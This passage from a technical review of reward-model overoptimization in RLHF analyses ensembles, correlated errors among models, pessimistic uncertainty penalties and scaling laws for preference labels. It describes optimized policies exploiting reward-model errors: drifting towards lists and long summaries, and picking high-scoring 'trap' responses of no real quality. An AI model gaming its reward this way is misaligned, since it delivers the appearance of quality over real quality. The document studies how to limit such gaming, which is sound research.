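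The five scores for C are therefore compatible with a true quality of 3.0 and almost no error, or with a true quality of 1.0 and an error of about 2 points in every member. Adding members would not show which is correct. Gleave and Irving suggested, by extrapolating their results, that ensembles of thousands of models might estimate uncertainty well enough. Ensembles that large would measure disagreement very precisely, but disagreement contains no information about errors that all the members share.

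The same ambiguity affects the measurements by Eisenstein and colleagues. On Reddit summaries, models with different pretraining confirmed 76% of the improvement that the selecting model had reported, and models with the same pretraining confirmed 89%. If the scores are normally distributed, these percentages equal the correlation between two models' scores, which is

(Var(q) + ρσ²) / (Var(q) + σ²),

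where q is true quality. If models with different pretraining have independent errors, the 76% is all real improvement. If true quality instead varies as much as each model's error, ρ is about 0.52 with different pretraining and about 0.77 with the same pretraining. Five members would then be worth about 1.6 independent ones with different pretraining and 1.2 with the same pretraining. The scores fit both explanations equally well.

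Deciding between them requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check. Researchers often use another reward model instead, which has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if these errors are independent of the members' errors, they look exactly like an error that all the members share, because the same wrong number is subtracted from every member's score. In a simulation where the true error variance of the mean was 0.625, comparing the members with one noisy outside model gave an estimate of 1.63. Using two outside models with independent errors corrected the estimate to 0.62. But if the outside model makes the same mistakes as the members, the comparison hides those mistakes.

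### How much further an ensemble can search

Afrin and Shihab also connect error variance to optimization pressure. Suppose that best-of-n chooses among K candidates, and let v be the error variance of the combined score. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the chance that a given candidate's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). The chance that any of the K errors exceeds t is at most K times as large, which becomes small once t is well above √(2v log K). A similar argument shows that the expected overstatement of the selected response is at most

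√(2v log K),

apart from any constant by which the members overrate all responses to the prompt.

An ensemble divides v by its effective number of members, so log K must be that many times as large to reach the same bound. With five members and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 1.67. If one model reaches the bound at K = 1,000, this ensemble reaches it at 1,000^1.67, or about 100,000 candidates. As more members are added, the effective number approaches 2 and the number of candidates approaches 1,000,000. If the five members' errors were independent, the ensemble would reach the bound at 10¹⁵ candidates. In terms of KL divergence, the five correlated members extend the search from 5.9 nats to 10.5, and adding more members with the same correlation cannot extend it past 12.8.

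These figures are calculated from an upper bound and are not predictions for a real reward model. For large K, the bound is nearly exact for the largest of K independent normal errors. But best-of-n may select a response with a smaller error if its true quality is high enough. In the normal example where true quality varies as much as a single model's error, the five-member ensemble reaches the single model's overstatement at about 850,000 candidates, not 100,000.

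The calculation also measures how much the combined score overstates quality, not whether true quality declines. As with a single model, shared errors that are normally distributed and unrelated to quality only limit how steeply quality rises with the combined score. With ρ = 0.5, five members raise that slope from 0.5 to 0.625, and adding more such members cannot raise it past 0.67. Other errors, such as an excessive preference for length, can cause true quality to decline. The covariance formula shows that averaging leaves the shared part of these errors in place, but it does not measure the harm they do.

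Afrin and Shihab tested four reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and measured an effective number of about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. Going from one model to four reduced how much the ensemble overstated the quality of its top-scored response out of 32, from 1.19 to 0.80 with one response generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The selected responses themselves improved less. Their shortfall from the best available response fell from 1.80 to 1.62 with the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 with the second.

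These measurements treated the scores of a Llama-based reward model as true quality, so that model's errors may have inflated the apparent correlation. Such models can be unreliable for this purpose. The scores of two held-out reward models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

A further test avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and reward models selected among them. Using the mean of five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other rule was clearly better than the mean. The minimum and the uncertainty-penalized mean each selected a correct answer for 10.8% of the 120 test problems, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean, a difference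 of one problem.

This evidence is limited because the test covers a single task and the small model solved only 3% of the problems on an average attempt, which left few correct answers to find. It supports the claim that an ensemble helps somewhat even when its members' errors are correlated, but it isn't enough to rank the rules.

### Which kinds of diversity lower the correlation

Large studies of language models that answer questions or act as judges suggest that using models from different companies does less to make their errors independent than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences are logically related. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

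The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was correct on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but made errors independently, the majority vote was correct on about 94%.

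The formula implies that adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges, and the first five were already equivalent to 1.96. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, which is closer to reward modelling, the effective number was 2.0.

Part of the correlation could arise because some items are hard for everyone. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and models may share a reasonable minority reading of them. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the real and simulated majorities, or 13.5% with a finer grouping. Human annotators were more independent than the models, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 in the three data sets.

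Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33%.

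Random choice is a low baseline for how often models make the same error, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But a shared error harms an ensemble just as much whether the models make it because it is plausible or because they were built from the same base model.

In a regression on the Hugging Face data, the estimated agreement between two models of average accuracy is about 40% when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Sharing a company adds 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture adds 8. Choosing models that share neither therefore lowers the agreement from roughly 54% to 40%, which is still far above chance.

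More accurate models agree with each other more often. In the Stanford data, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 percentage points more often than two average ones, while coming from the same company adds only 2 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that accurate models make similar errors even when their companies and architectures differ.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy and divides by the largest possible excess:

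(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of one means they agree perfectly. When Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly capable models from other developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a preliminary analysis, harder questions explained little of the trend, and switching to Mamba, a different architecture, did not appear to be enough to restore diversity.

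None of these three studies used responses from a policy optimized against the reward models, so the correlations may differ during such optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged during PPO, especially when the models' pretraining differed. Averaging could therefore cancel a larger share of the error, but the policies still drifted towards using lists, writing long summaries and leaving out numbers.

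## Penalizing uncertain rewards

No ensemble removes every error, but a developer can try to train the policy to avoid responses whose scores are likely to be wrong. *Pessimism* means optimizing a cautious lower estimate of each response's quality instead of the best estimate. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed data set and cannot collect new data to check its estimates. The conservative ensemble rules are one form of pessimism.

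### Why a lower bound helps

Suppose that a reward model's score r(y) never differs from the true quality q(y) by more than b(y), which may vary between responses. Then L(y) = r(y) − b(y) is a *lower confidence bound*, a number that true quality cannot fall below. If ŷ is the candidate with the highest L, then for any other candidate y′,

q(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y′) ≥ q(y′) − 2b(y′).

The selected response is at most 2b(y′) worse than y′, so the limit on the loss depends only on the uncertainty about y′. Selecting by the plain score allows a loss of b(y′) + b(ŷ), and b(ŷ) may be very large because a search for high scores tends to find overrated responses. Adding candidates cannot lower the highest L, so the guaranteed minimum never falls, though true quality can still fall towards it, as with the worst-case rule.

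In practice nobody knows b(y), so developers subtract λu(y), where u(y) is an estimate of uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. This helps only if u is high where the error is high. Suppose an overrated response has a score of 3.0 and a true quality of 1.0, while a rival's score and true quality are both 2.5. With λ = 1, the penalty corrects the choice only if u is more than 0.5 higher for the overrated response. If u measures disagreement within an ensemble, an error that all the members share does not raise u, so the penalty does not correct it.

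A penalty can also lower expected quality, even when the uncertainty estimate is good. If the developer's beliefs about the reward are correct, selecting by the posterior mean already maximizes expected quality. The penalty helps protect against errors in those beliefs.

### One formula for three ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the ensemble rules from a single expression. They replace a response's score with a probability distribution p(r) over its possible rewards. With five ensemble members, p can give each member's score a probability of one fifth. An imaginary adversary may then replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The *effective reward* is the lowest value that the adversary can reach:

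r_eff = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)], and let Q*(r) = p(r)·e^(−r/β)/Z, which is p tilted towards low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence of Q from Q* and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

r_eff = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

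Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

r_eff = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − ...,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃ measures its skew. When β is very large, only the mean remains. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β approaches zero, the lowest reward dominates the average of e^(−r/β), and the formula becomes the worst-case rule.

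Response B from the ensemble example, with scores of 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 6.0, shows how far the variance penalty can depart from the full formula:

| β | Effective reward of B | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 2.4 (mean) | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | −13.8 |
| near 0 | 1.4 (minimum) | falls without limit |

At β = 1, the variance penalty already puts B's penalized score below the lowest score any member gave it. The variance is large only because one score is unusually high, but a high outlier increases the penalty as much as a low one does. Hahami and colleagues point out the same defect for small β.

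Each rule makes a different assumption about the error:

- *Mean*: Disagreement is no reason for caution, because the members' errors are as likely to lower the average as to raise it.
- *Variance penalty*: Beliefs about the reward are roughly normal, and so symmetric and without heavy tails.
- *Worst case*: The most negative member may be right however many others contradict it, but true quality is no lower than that member's score.

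The adversary can only shift probability among rewards that p considers possible, so none of the three rules protects against shared errors.

By default, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the strength of the policy's KL penalty, so that λ needs no separate tuning. A policy with a weaker KL penalty then faces a larger uncertainty penalty. But with the KL penalty of 0.01 from Coste and colleagues' earlier experiments, λ would be 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 they used in some PPO runs. A variance estimated from five ensemble members also has a typical error of 71%, and a large λ magnifies that error. Hahami and colleagues allow β and the KL penalty's strength to differ, and they suggest that choosing λ freely may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty.

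The paper has no experiments, and its derivation does not show that pessimism improves true quality. A Bayesian argument in the same paper gives +β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The minus sign comes from the decision to guard against an adversary.

### A guarantee for best-of-n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) make the strongest theoretical claim that pessimism prevents overoptimization. They assume that scores and true quality both lie between 0 and R, and measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between score and true quality over the starting policy's responses.

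The analysis depends on *coverage*, which describes how well the starting policy π₀ represents the responses that another policy π prefers:

C(π) = the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses written by π.

A policy that writes only the best tenth of the starting policy's responses, in their original proportions, has C = 10, and one that keeps only responses with a total original probability of one in 10,000 has C = 10,000. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's error on π's responses is at most ε√C(π). A policy that shifts towards responses that were originally rare can therefore magnify an error that was small on average.

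Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as probable as it was, so its C is at most n and its average error at most ε√n. Huang and colleagues show that, compared with any policy whose coverage is C, best-of-n loses at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

provided that n is large enough relative to C. The first term shrinks as the search finds better responses, while the second grows as it finds larger errors. They also construct cases in which the loss really does grow in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and best-of-n does not decline at all under independent normal errors.

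A small example shows the problem. Suppose the starting policy writes three kinds of response:

| Kind | Share of responses | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.99% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Trap | 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model is wrong about one response in 10,000, so ε = 0.01. Average quality rises from 0.35 for a random draw to 0.79 for the best of 50, then falls to 0.29 for the best of 10,000. It is almost zero for the best of 50,000, because a sample that large nearly always contains a trap.

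The alternative algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has three steps:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (r − t)/β), choosing the cutoff t so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

If the algorithm accepts nothing, it returns one more random draw. With enough samples, it approximates the policy that maximizes the average score minus β(C − 1)/2. This penalty is β times a χ²-divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratios and so discourages concentrating on rare responses. Above the cutoff, a response's weight grows only linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as it does under a KL penalty.

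In the example, with β = 0.0032, the cutoff is 0.77. Good responses get a weight of 9.9 and traps a weight of 72. Since traps were originally one response in 10,000, the algorithm returns a trap only 0.7% of the time, and average quality is 0.79. It considers an average of 72 responses, including the one it accepts. Drawing 50,000 responses would make the estimate of the cutoff more precise but would not make the algorithm return traps more often.

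The main theorem states that, once n exceeds roughly R/β times a logarithmic factor, the algorithm's loss relative to a policy with coverage C is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

With β = ε/√C, all three terms are proportional to ε√C. No algorithm that uses only samples, their probabilities and their scores can guarantee a loss below ε√C/4. Best-of-n cannot match this rate in general, even with the ideal n, because its worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). But a well-chosen n comes close if the best policy makes no response much more probable than it was under the original policy.

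### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem has an advantage over ensembles because it covers errors that every reward model shares, as long as the average squared error on the starting policy's responses is small. It doesn't require errors to be independent, normally distributed or visible as disagreement between reward models.

But the guarantee only sets a minimum level of performance. Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic", yet they note that its performance may decline as n grows if it starts above that level, so true quality can still peak before it settles.

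The best β also depends on ε and C, which a developer normally does not know. A β that is too small makes the term ε²/β large, and overoptimization returns. In the example, with as many samples as the algorithm needs, average quality changes with β as follows:

| β | Chance of returning a trap | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| 0.0032 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.0001 | 20% | 0.64 |
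| 0.00002 | 100% | 0.00 |

With the algorithm, true quality levels off as n grows instead of peaking and then falling, because β now controls optimization pressure. Quality still rises and then falls as β shrinks. The algorithm is useful nonetheless, because a developer can use more computation without accidentally applying more pressure.

The theorem also concerns selection from a fixed starting policy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that reached the same rate with a χ² penalty during training, but their own experiments test only selection.

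In those experiments, several language models each generated about 20,000 responses per problem, and four open reward models selected among the responses. A program checked the final answers. With OASST, the weakest reward model, accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems rose and then fell under best-of-n, but rose and levelled off under the pessimistic algorithm.

The table shows the relative change in accuracy at n = 8,192 (8.0 nats) from the starting policy, Mistral-7B. MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems.

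| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

The standard errors are about 2 points on GSM8K and 7 to 12 points on MATH. Pessimism turned a loss into a gain with OASST but made little difference or did worse with the stronger reward models. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best β they found but kept n fixed. They report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed similarly. They expected this because their theory predicts that best-of-n does well when the ideal policy spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, as it does on problems with right and wrong answers.

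### Uncertainty from a single reward model

The χ² penalty treats all rare responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) considers this too conservative and instead estimates the uncertainty of each response. Its method needs only one reward model and reverses a technique for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. A small network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. When the predictor does this badly for a response, the response is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers its score.

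The researchers trained the predictor, without labels, to match the output of the reward model's first ten layers on up to 5,000 examples from GSM8K's training problems. At selection time, they put the reward and the prediction error on a common scale and combined them with a weight between 0 (reward only) and 1 (uncertainty only). The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was a DeBERTa-based model from the OpenAssistant project. They tested n up to 512, or 5.2 nats, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

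| Task | Selection by | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward only | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Reward and uncertainty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Uncertainty only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward only | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward and uncertainty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Uncertainty only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward only | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Reward and uncertainty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
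| | Uncertainty only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty raised the peak and made the decline much smaller. Accuracy on GSM8K still drops 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it improves monotonically. On BigBench-Hard the drop is 7.5 points. The method therefore reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it, even within a fairly short search.

On two of the three tasks, using the prediction error alone and ignoring the reward model worked best. The prediction error must therefore do more than flag unreliable rewards, since it is a better guide to correctness than this reward model. Formatting may be part of the reason. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and the researchers explain that selecting for familiarity at least filters out badly formatted answers. In one of their examples, the penalty moved a long, incorrect answer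 that lacked the required format from first of 1,000 in the reward model's ranking to 996th. The benefit could be smaller on open-ended tasks, where good responses have no standard form.

The method's performance depended heavily on how uncertainty was estimated. On GSM8K at n = 512 and a weight of 0.8, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor learned to reproduce the reward model's features, but 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a random network. A predictor with the reward model's full architecture reproduced the features more accurately than a simplified one, but selection with it was worse because it also predicted unfamiliar responses well, so its error no longer clearly identified them. The weight mattered less once it was large enough. Accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8.

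Their theoretical analysis assumes that the reward model is exactly right along the directions in feature space that its training data cover and wrong only along the others, so uncertainty is high exactly where the error is. A reward model that overrates long answers of a familiar kind violates this assumption, and the predictor would not detect the error. The analysis also assumes that true quality is normally distributed, so quality under plain best-of-n never declines and only improves more slowly than under the pessimistic rule. The theorem therefore proves that the pessimistic rule achieves a higher gain, but it does not address the decline.

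A *Bayesian last layer* is an alternative that also suits reinforcement learning. Many reward models compute a score by multiplying a response's features by a final set of weights. This method keeps a normal distribution over those weights instead of a single value for each, which gives every score a mean and a variance. The variance is high for combinations of features about which the labels provide little information. Hahami and colleagues favour this design because its distribution is exactly normal, so the variance penalty equals the full effective reward. It also needs only one pass through the reward model. But like several heads on a shared network, it cannot represent uncertainty about anything its features leave out.

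### A claim that conservatism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that conservative training can make later overoptimization worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each policy further against a proxy, the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage as the total amount by which the proxy's relative gain exceeded the gain in accuracy over the run. The damage was 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the weakest DPO penalty to the strongest.

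"Conservatism" in this experiment means staying close to the original model during DPO. The second stage optimized the plain mean of the ensemble, so the experiment doesn't test an uncertainty penalty. The DPO penalty strength also determined the KL penalty in the second stage, so the three runs differed in both stages.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. It describes the perfect rank correlation as statistically significant, but three unrelated results would appear in increasing order by chance one time in six.

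Another problem with the measure of damage is that it divides both the reward and the accuracy by their starting values. In the run with the weakest penalty, the gap between the two results reached about −3 million, which suggests a starting value close to zero. A negative gap means that accuracy had grown more than the reward in relative terms, which is the opposite of overoptimization. The gap was negative for most of the training, but the measure counts only the positive parts.

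The measurements do not support the proposed mechanism either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a strong penalty makes the policy's output less varied and takes it outside the reward models' training data. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, and the most conservative policy was closest to the training data. The proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with the penalty, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. Disagreement among the reward models increased from 1.80 to 2.09, which may deserve a larger study, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that penalizing uncertain rewards backfires.

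### Plateaus, moved peaks and missed improvement

A penalty on rare responses can produce a plateau because it limits optimization pressure. In the worked example, InferenceTimePessimism never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of 72, which keeps the KL divergence below 4.3 nats no matter how many responses it draws. True quality levels off because the policy stops changing, much as it does under a strong KL penalty.

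Penalties on individual responses let the search continue, so their effect depends on how well the uncertainty estimate tracks the reward model's error. True quality still declined, though by less, with Yu and colleagues' method and with Coste and colleagues' variance penalty in PPO without a KL penalty. Zhai and colleagues saw no decline during their run, which does not rule out a later one. These results are consistent with the penalties moving the peak in true quality to a higher optimization pressure. A penalty at least as large as the reward model's error on every response would keep true quality from falling below a guaranteed minimum, but no experiment here shows that an uncertainty estimate achieves this.

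Either kind of penalty can also reject real improvements. Suppose the rare responses in the example had a true quality of 1.0 instead of being traps. Their scores would be the same, so no method that uses only the scores could distinguish the two cases. InferenceTimePessimism would still return one of these responses only 0.7% of the time, and average quality would stay at 0.80. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50,000 responses would raise it to almost 1.0.

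The experiments show this drawback when the reward model is good. With ArmoRM selecting Mistral-7B's answers on GSM8K, the gain was about a sixth smaller with caution than with best-of-n.

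## More preference labels and fewer random mistakes in them

Ensembles and uncertainty penalties limit the damage that a reward model's errors do. Better training data could remove some of the errors themselves. In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues varied the amount of gold-model data up to 90,000 comparisons, for reward models of every size they had. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Beyond that threshold, more labels led to higher gold scores and less decline, and larger reward models generally improved faster. (The common threshold contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so it may be peculiar to this setup.)

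The improvement came from new labels, not from longer training. Random guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes through the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. The extra passes did not change the gold score after optimization, while the 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially.

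Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients α and β change with the number of labels, so their results can't be used to calculate where the peak would lie with ten times as much data. They suspected that reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, however they had reached that loss, and the gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. But most of their data points were averages over several random seeds. Coste and colleagues later found that validation loss poorly predicted which individual reward models would overoptimize. Loss may predict how reward models behave on average but not how any one of them will behave.

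### A limit set by the number of labels

Aouad and colleagues supplied a law in September 2026. Their model has a large pool of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Someone chooses M pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality, and the policy may then move K nats from a starting policy that ignores quality. The average gain in gold score is at most

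σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, and each term has its own short proof.

The proof for K starts from a general inequality. After a policy moves by K nats, the average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the starting policy's average of e^f. Let X be a response's gold score minus the starting policy's average score, and let f = tX for some positive t. The starting policy's average of e^(tX) is e^(t²σ²/2), so t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes this bound smallest gives the earlier limit of σ√(2K).

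The proof for M has four steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt.
2. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gives average quality.
3. The policy therefore cannot do better than a chooser who knows the exact gold scores of the compared responses and picks the best suitable one.
4. The best of N draws from the normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

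The last step holds because e^(tX) for the best draw is smaller than the sum of e^(tX) over all N draws, and that sum averages N·e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the best draw averages at most (log N)/t + tσ²/2, which is the expression from the first proof with log N in place of K. A data set of M comparisons can therefore support about log M nats of useful optimization.

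Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. If annotators compare every pair among √(2M) responses, exact labels give a full ranking, and the policy can pick the best of a random subset of about e^K of them. For large K and M, the gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √(2M) is half of log(2M), this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

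This construction uses the posterior mean as its proxy, so the expected quality of the optimized policy cannot fall as K grows. In the theory, optimizing beyond log M nats therefore produces a plateau. Aouad and colleagues warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization, but that risk comes from proxies that are worse than the ideal one.

The theory assumes that gold scores are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about any response outside the comparison. A real reward model, however, learns features that apply to all responses. If true quality depended only on ten known features, enough labels would determine their weights. The reward model could then rank every possible response, and the number of labels would no longer limit the gain. The theory uses the overlap p as a rough substitute for this kind of generalization.

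### The experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labelled pairs, in a single pass. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

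They fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to ten reward models at a time. With exact labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992 for the smallest proxies, 0.989 for the middle size and 0.972 for the largest. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted the smallest proxies far worse, with R² of 0.57 and 0.80. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exact solution for a KL penalty, which they calculated by reweighting the 8,192 responses. They did not train any policies.

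It is unclear from the data whether the gain grows with √(log M) or with log M itself. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well (R² = 0.990), and a statistical test showed no difference. For the two larger sizes with exact labels, √(log M) fitted better by the same test. The two forms are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √(log M) against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. They would differ more at larger M. Another 500-fold increase would add 77% as much gain as the first if the gain grows with √(log M), and just as much as the first if it grows with log M.

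The larger data sets also had more prompts and allowed more training updates. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest data set allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated data suggests that extra updates alone achieve little, but these results don't separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more varied prompts.

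### What more labels buy

Without p and the constants, the law reduces to a useful budget of log M nats and an attainable gain proportional to √(log M). This bare version gives:

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget (nats) | Attainable gain, relative to 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6.4 | 1.00 |
| 4,800 | 8.5 | 1.15 |
| 38,400 | 10.6 | 1.28 |
| 300,000 | 12.6 | 1.40 |
| 300 million | 19.5 | 1.75 |

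Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises the attainable gain by a factor of only 1.4. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which takes M⁴ comparisons, so a developer with 10,000 labels would need 10¹⁶. The published curves include an intercept a, so ratios between the measured gains need not match this table. The comparison counts are also rough, because the theory's two bounds on log M differ by a factor of two even before accounting for p.

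The law can be combined with Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, in which the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β). If the peak lies at log M nats and its height grows with √(log M), then α must stay constant while β shrinks as 1/√(log M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would cut β by 29%, and no finite number of labels would bring it to zero. On this reading, more labels raise and delay the peak but do not prevent the decline after it. The calculation goes beyond the evidence on the peak's position, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only its height.

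### Random mistakes in the labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with random label noise for the two smaller proxy sizes. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the gold scores, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favoured the response with the lower score. The gain still grew in the same way as the number of comparisons increased, but the fit was slightly looser, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963. The range of 97% to 99% in their abstract covers only the exact labels. With the smallest proxies, log M fitted marginally better than √(log M).

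The theory explains why random mistakes leave the form of the law unchanged. Suppose annotators compare every pair among m responses, and each response's score is the share of its comparisons it wins. Independent mistakes average out over the m − 1 comparisons, so for large m only responses of nearly equal quality are ranked in the wrong order. The upper limit stays the same, and the loss from choosing by these scores tends to zero. But the proof gives no practical estimate of how many labels are enough. If the noise scale equals σ, its bound on the loss drops below one standard deviation only at about 10⁷⁰ comparisons.

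This kind of noise is also fairly mild, because most of the mistakes fall on close pairs. The chance of a wrong label is 38% when the gold scores differ by half a point, 27% at one point and 5% at three points. Coste and colleagues used harsher noise, reversing 25% of the labels however large the difference. An experiment outside language modelling shows how much the distribution of mistakes can matter. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a policy learned to land a simulated spacecraft from comparisons alone, with about a quarter of the labels wrong in each noisy condition. Its average score dropped from 262 to 70 when mistakes were equally likely on every pair, but only to 258 when they fell on near-ties. A version of the method with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward, worked with both kinds of mistakes.

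Noise in real preference labels is probably uneven too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports suspect labels in public preference data sets regardless of annotation source, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

Random mistakes that are equally likely on every pair increase the number of labels needed to measure a preference. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 60% of pairs. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the longer response is labeled better in only 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of pairs. Its apparent advantage over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 5, and measuring an effect half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)².

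Correcting all of those mistakes would therefore help about as much as quadrupling the number of labels, which adds log 4 = 1.4 nats to the useful budget. Under the bare law, the attainable gain would rise by 6% with 300,000 comparisons and by 13% with 600. Cleaning can matter more near the threshold that Gao and colleagues found, because 4,000 labels, of which a quarter are wrong, are only as useful as about 1,000 clean ones.

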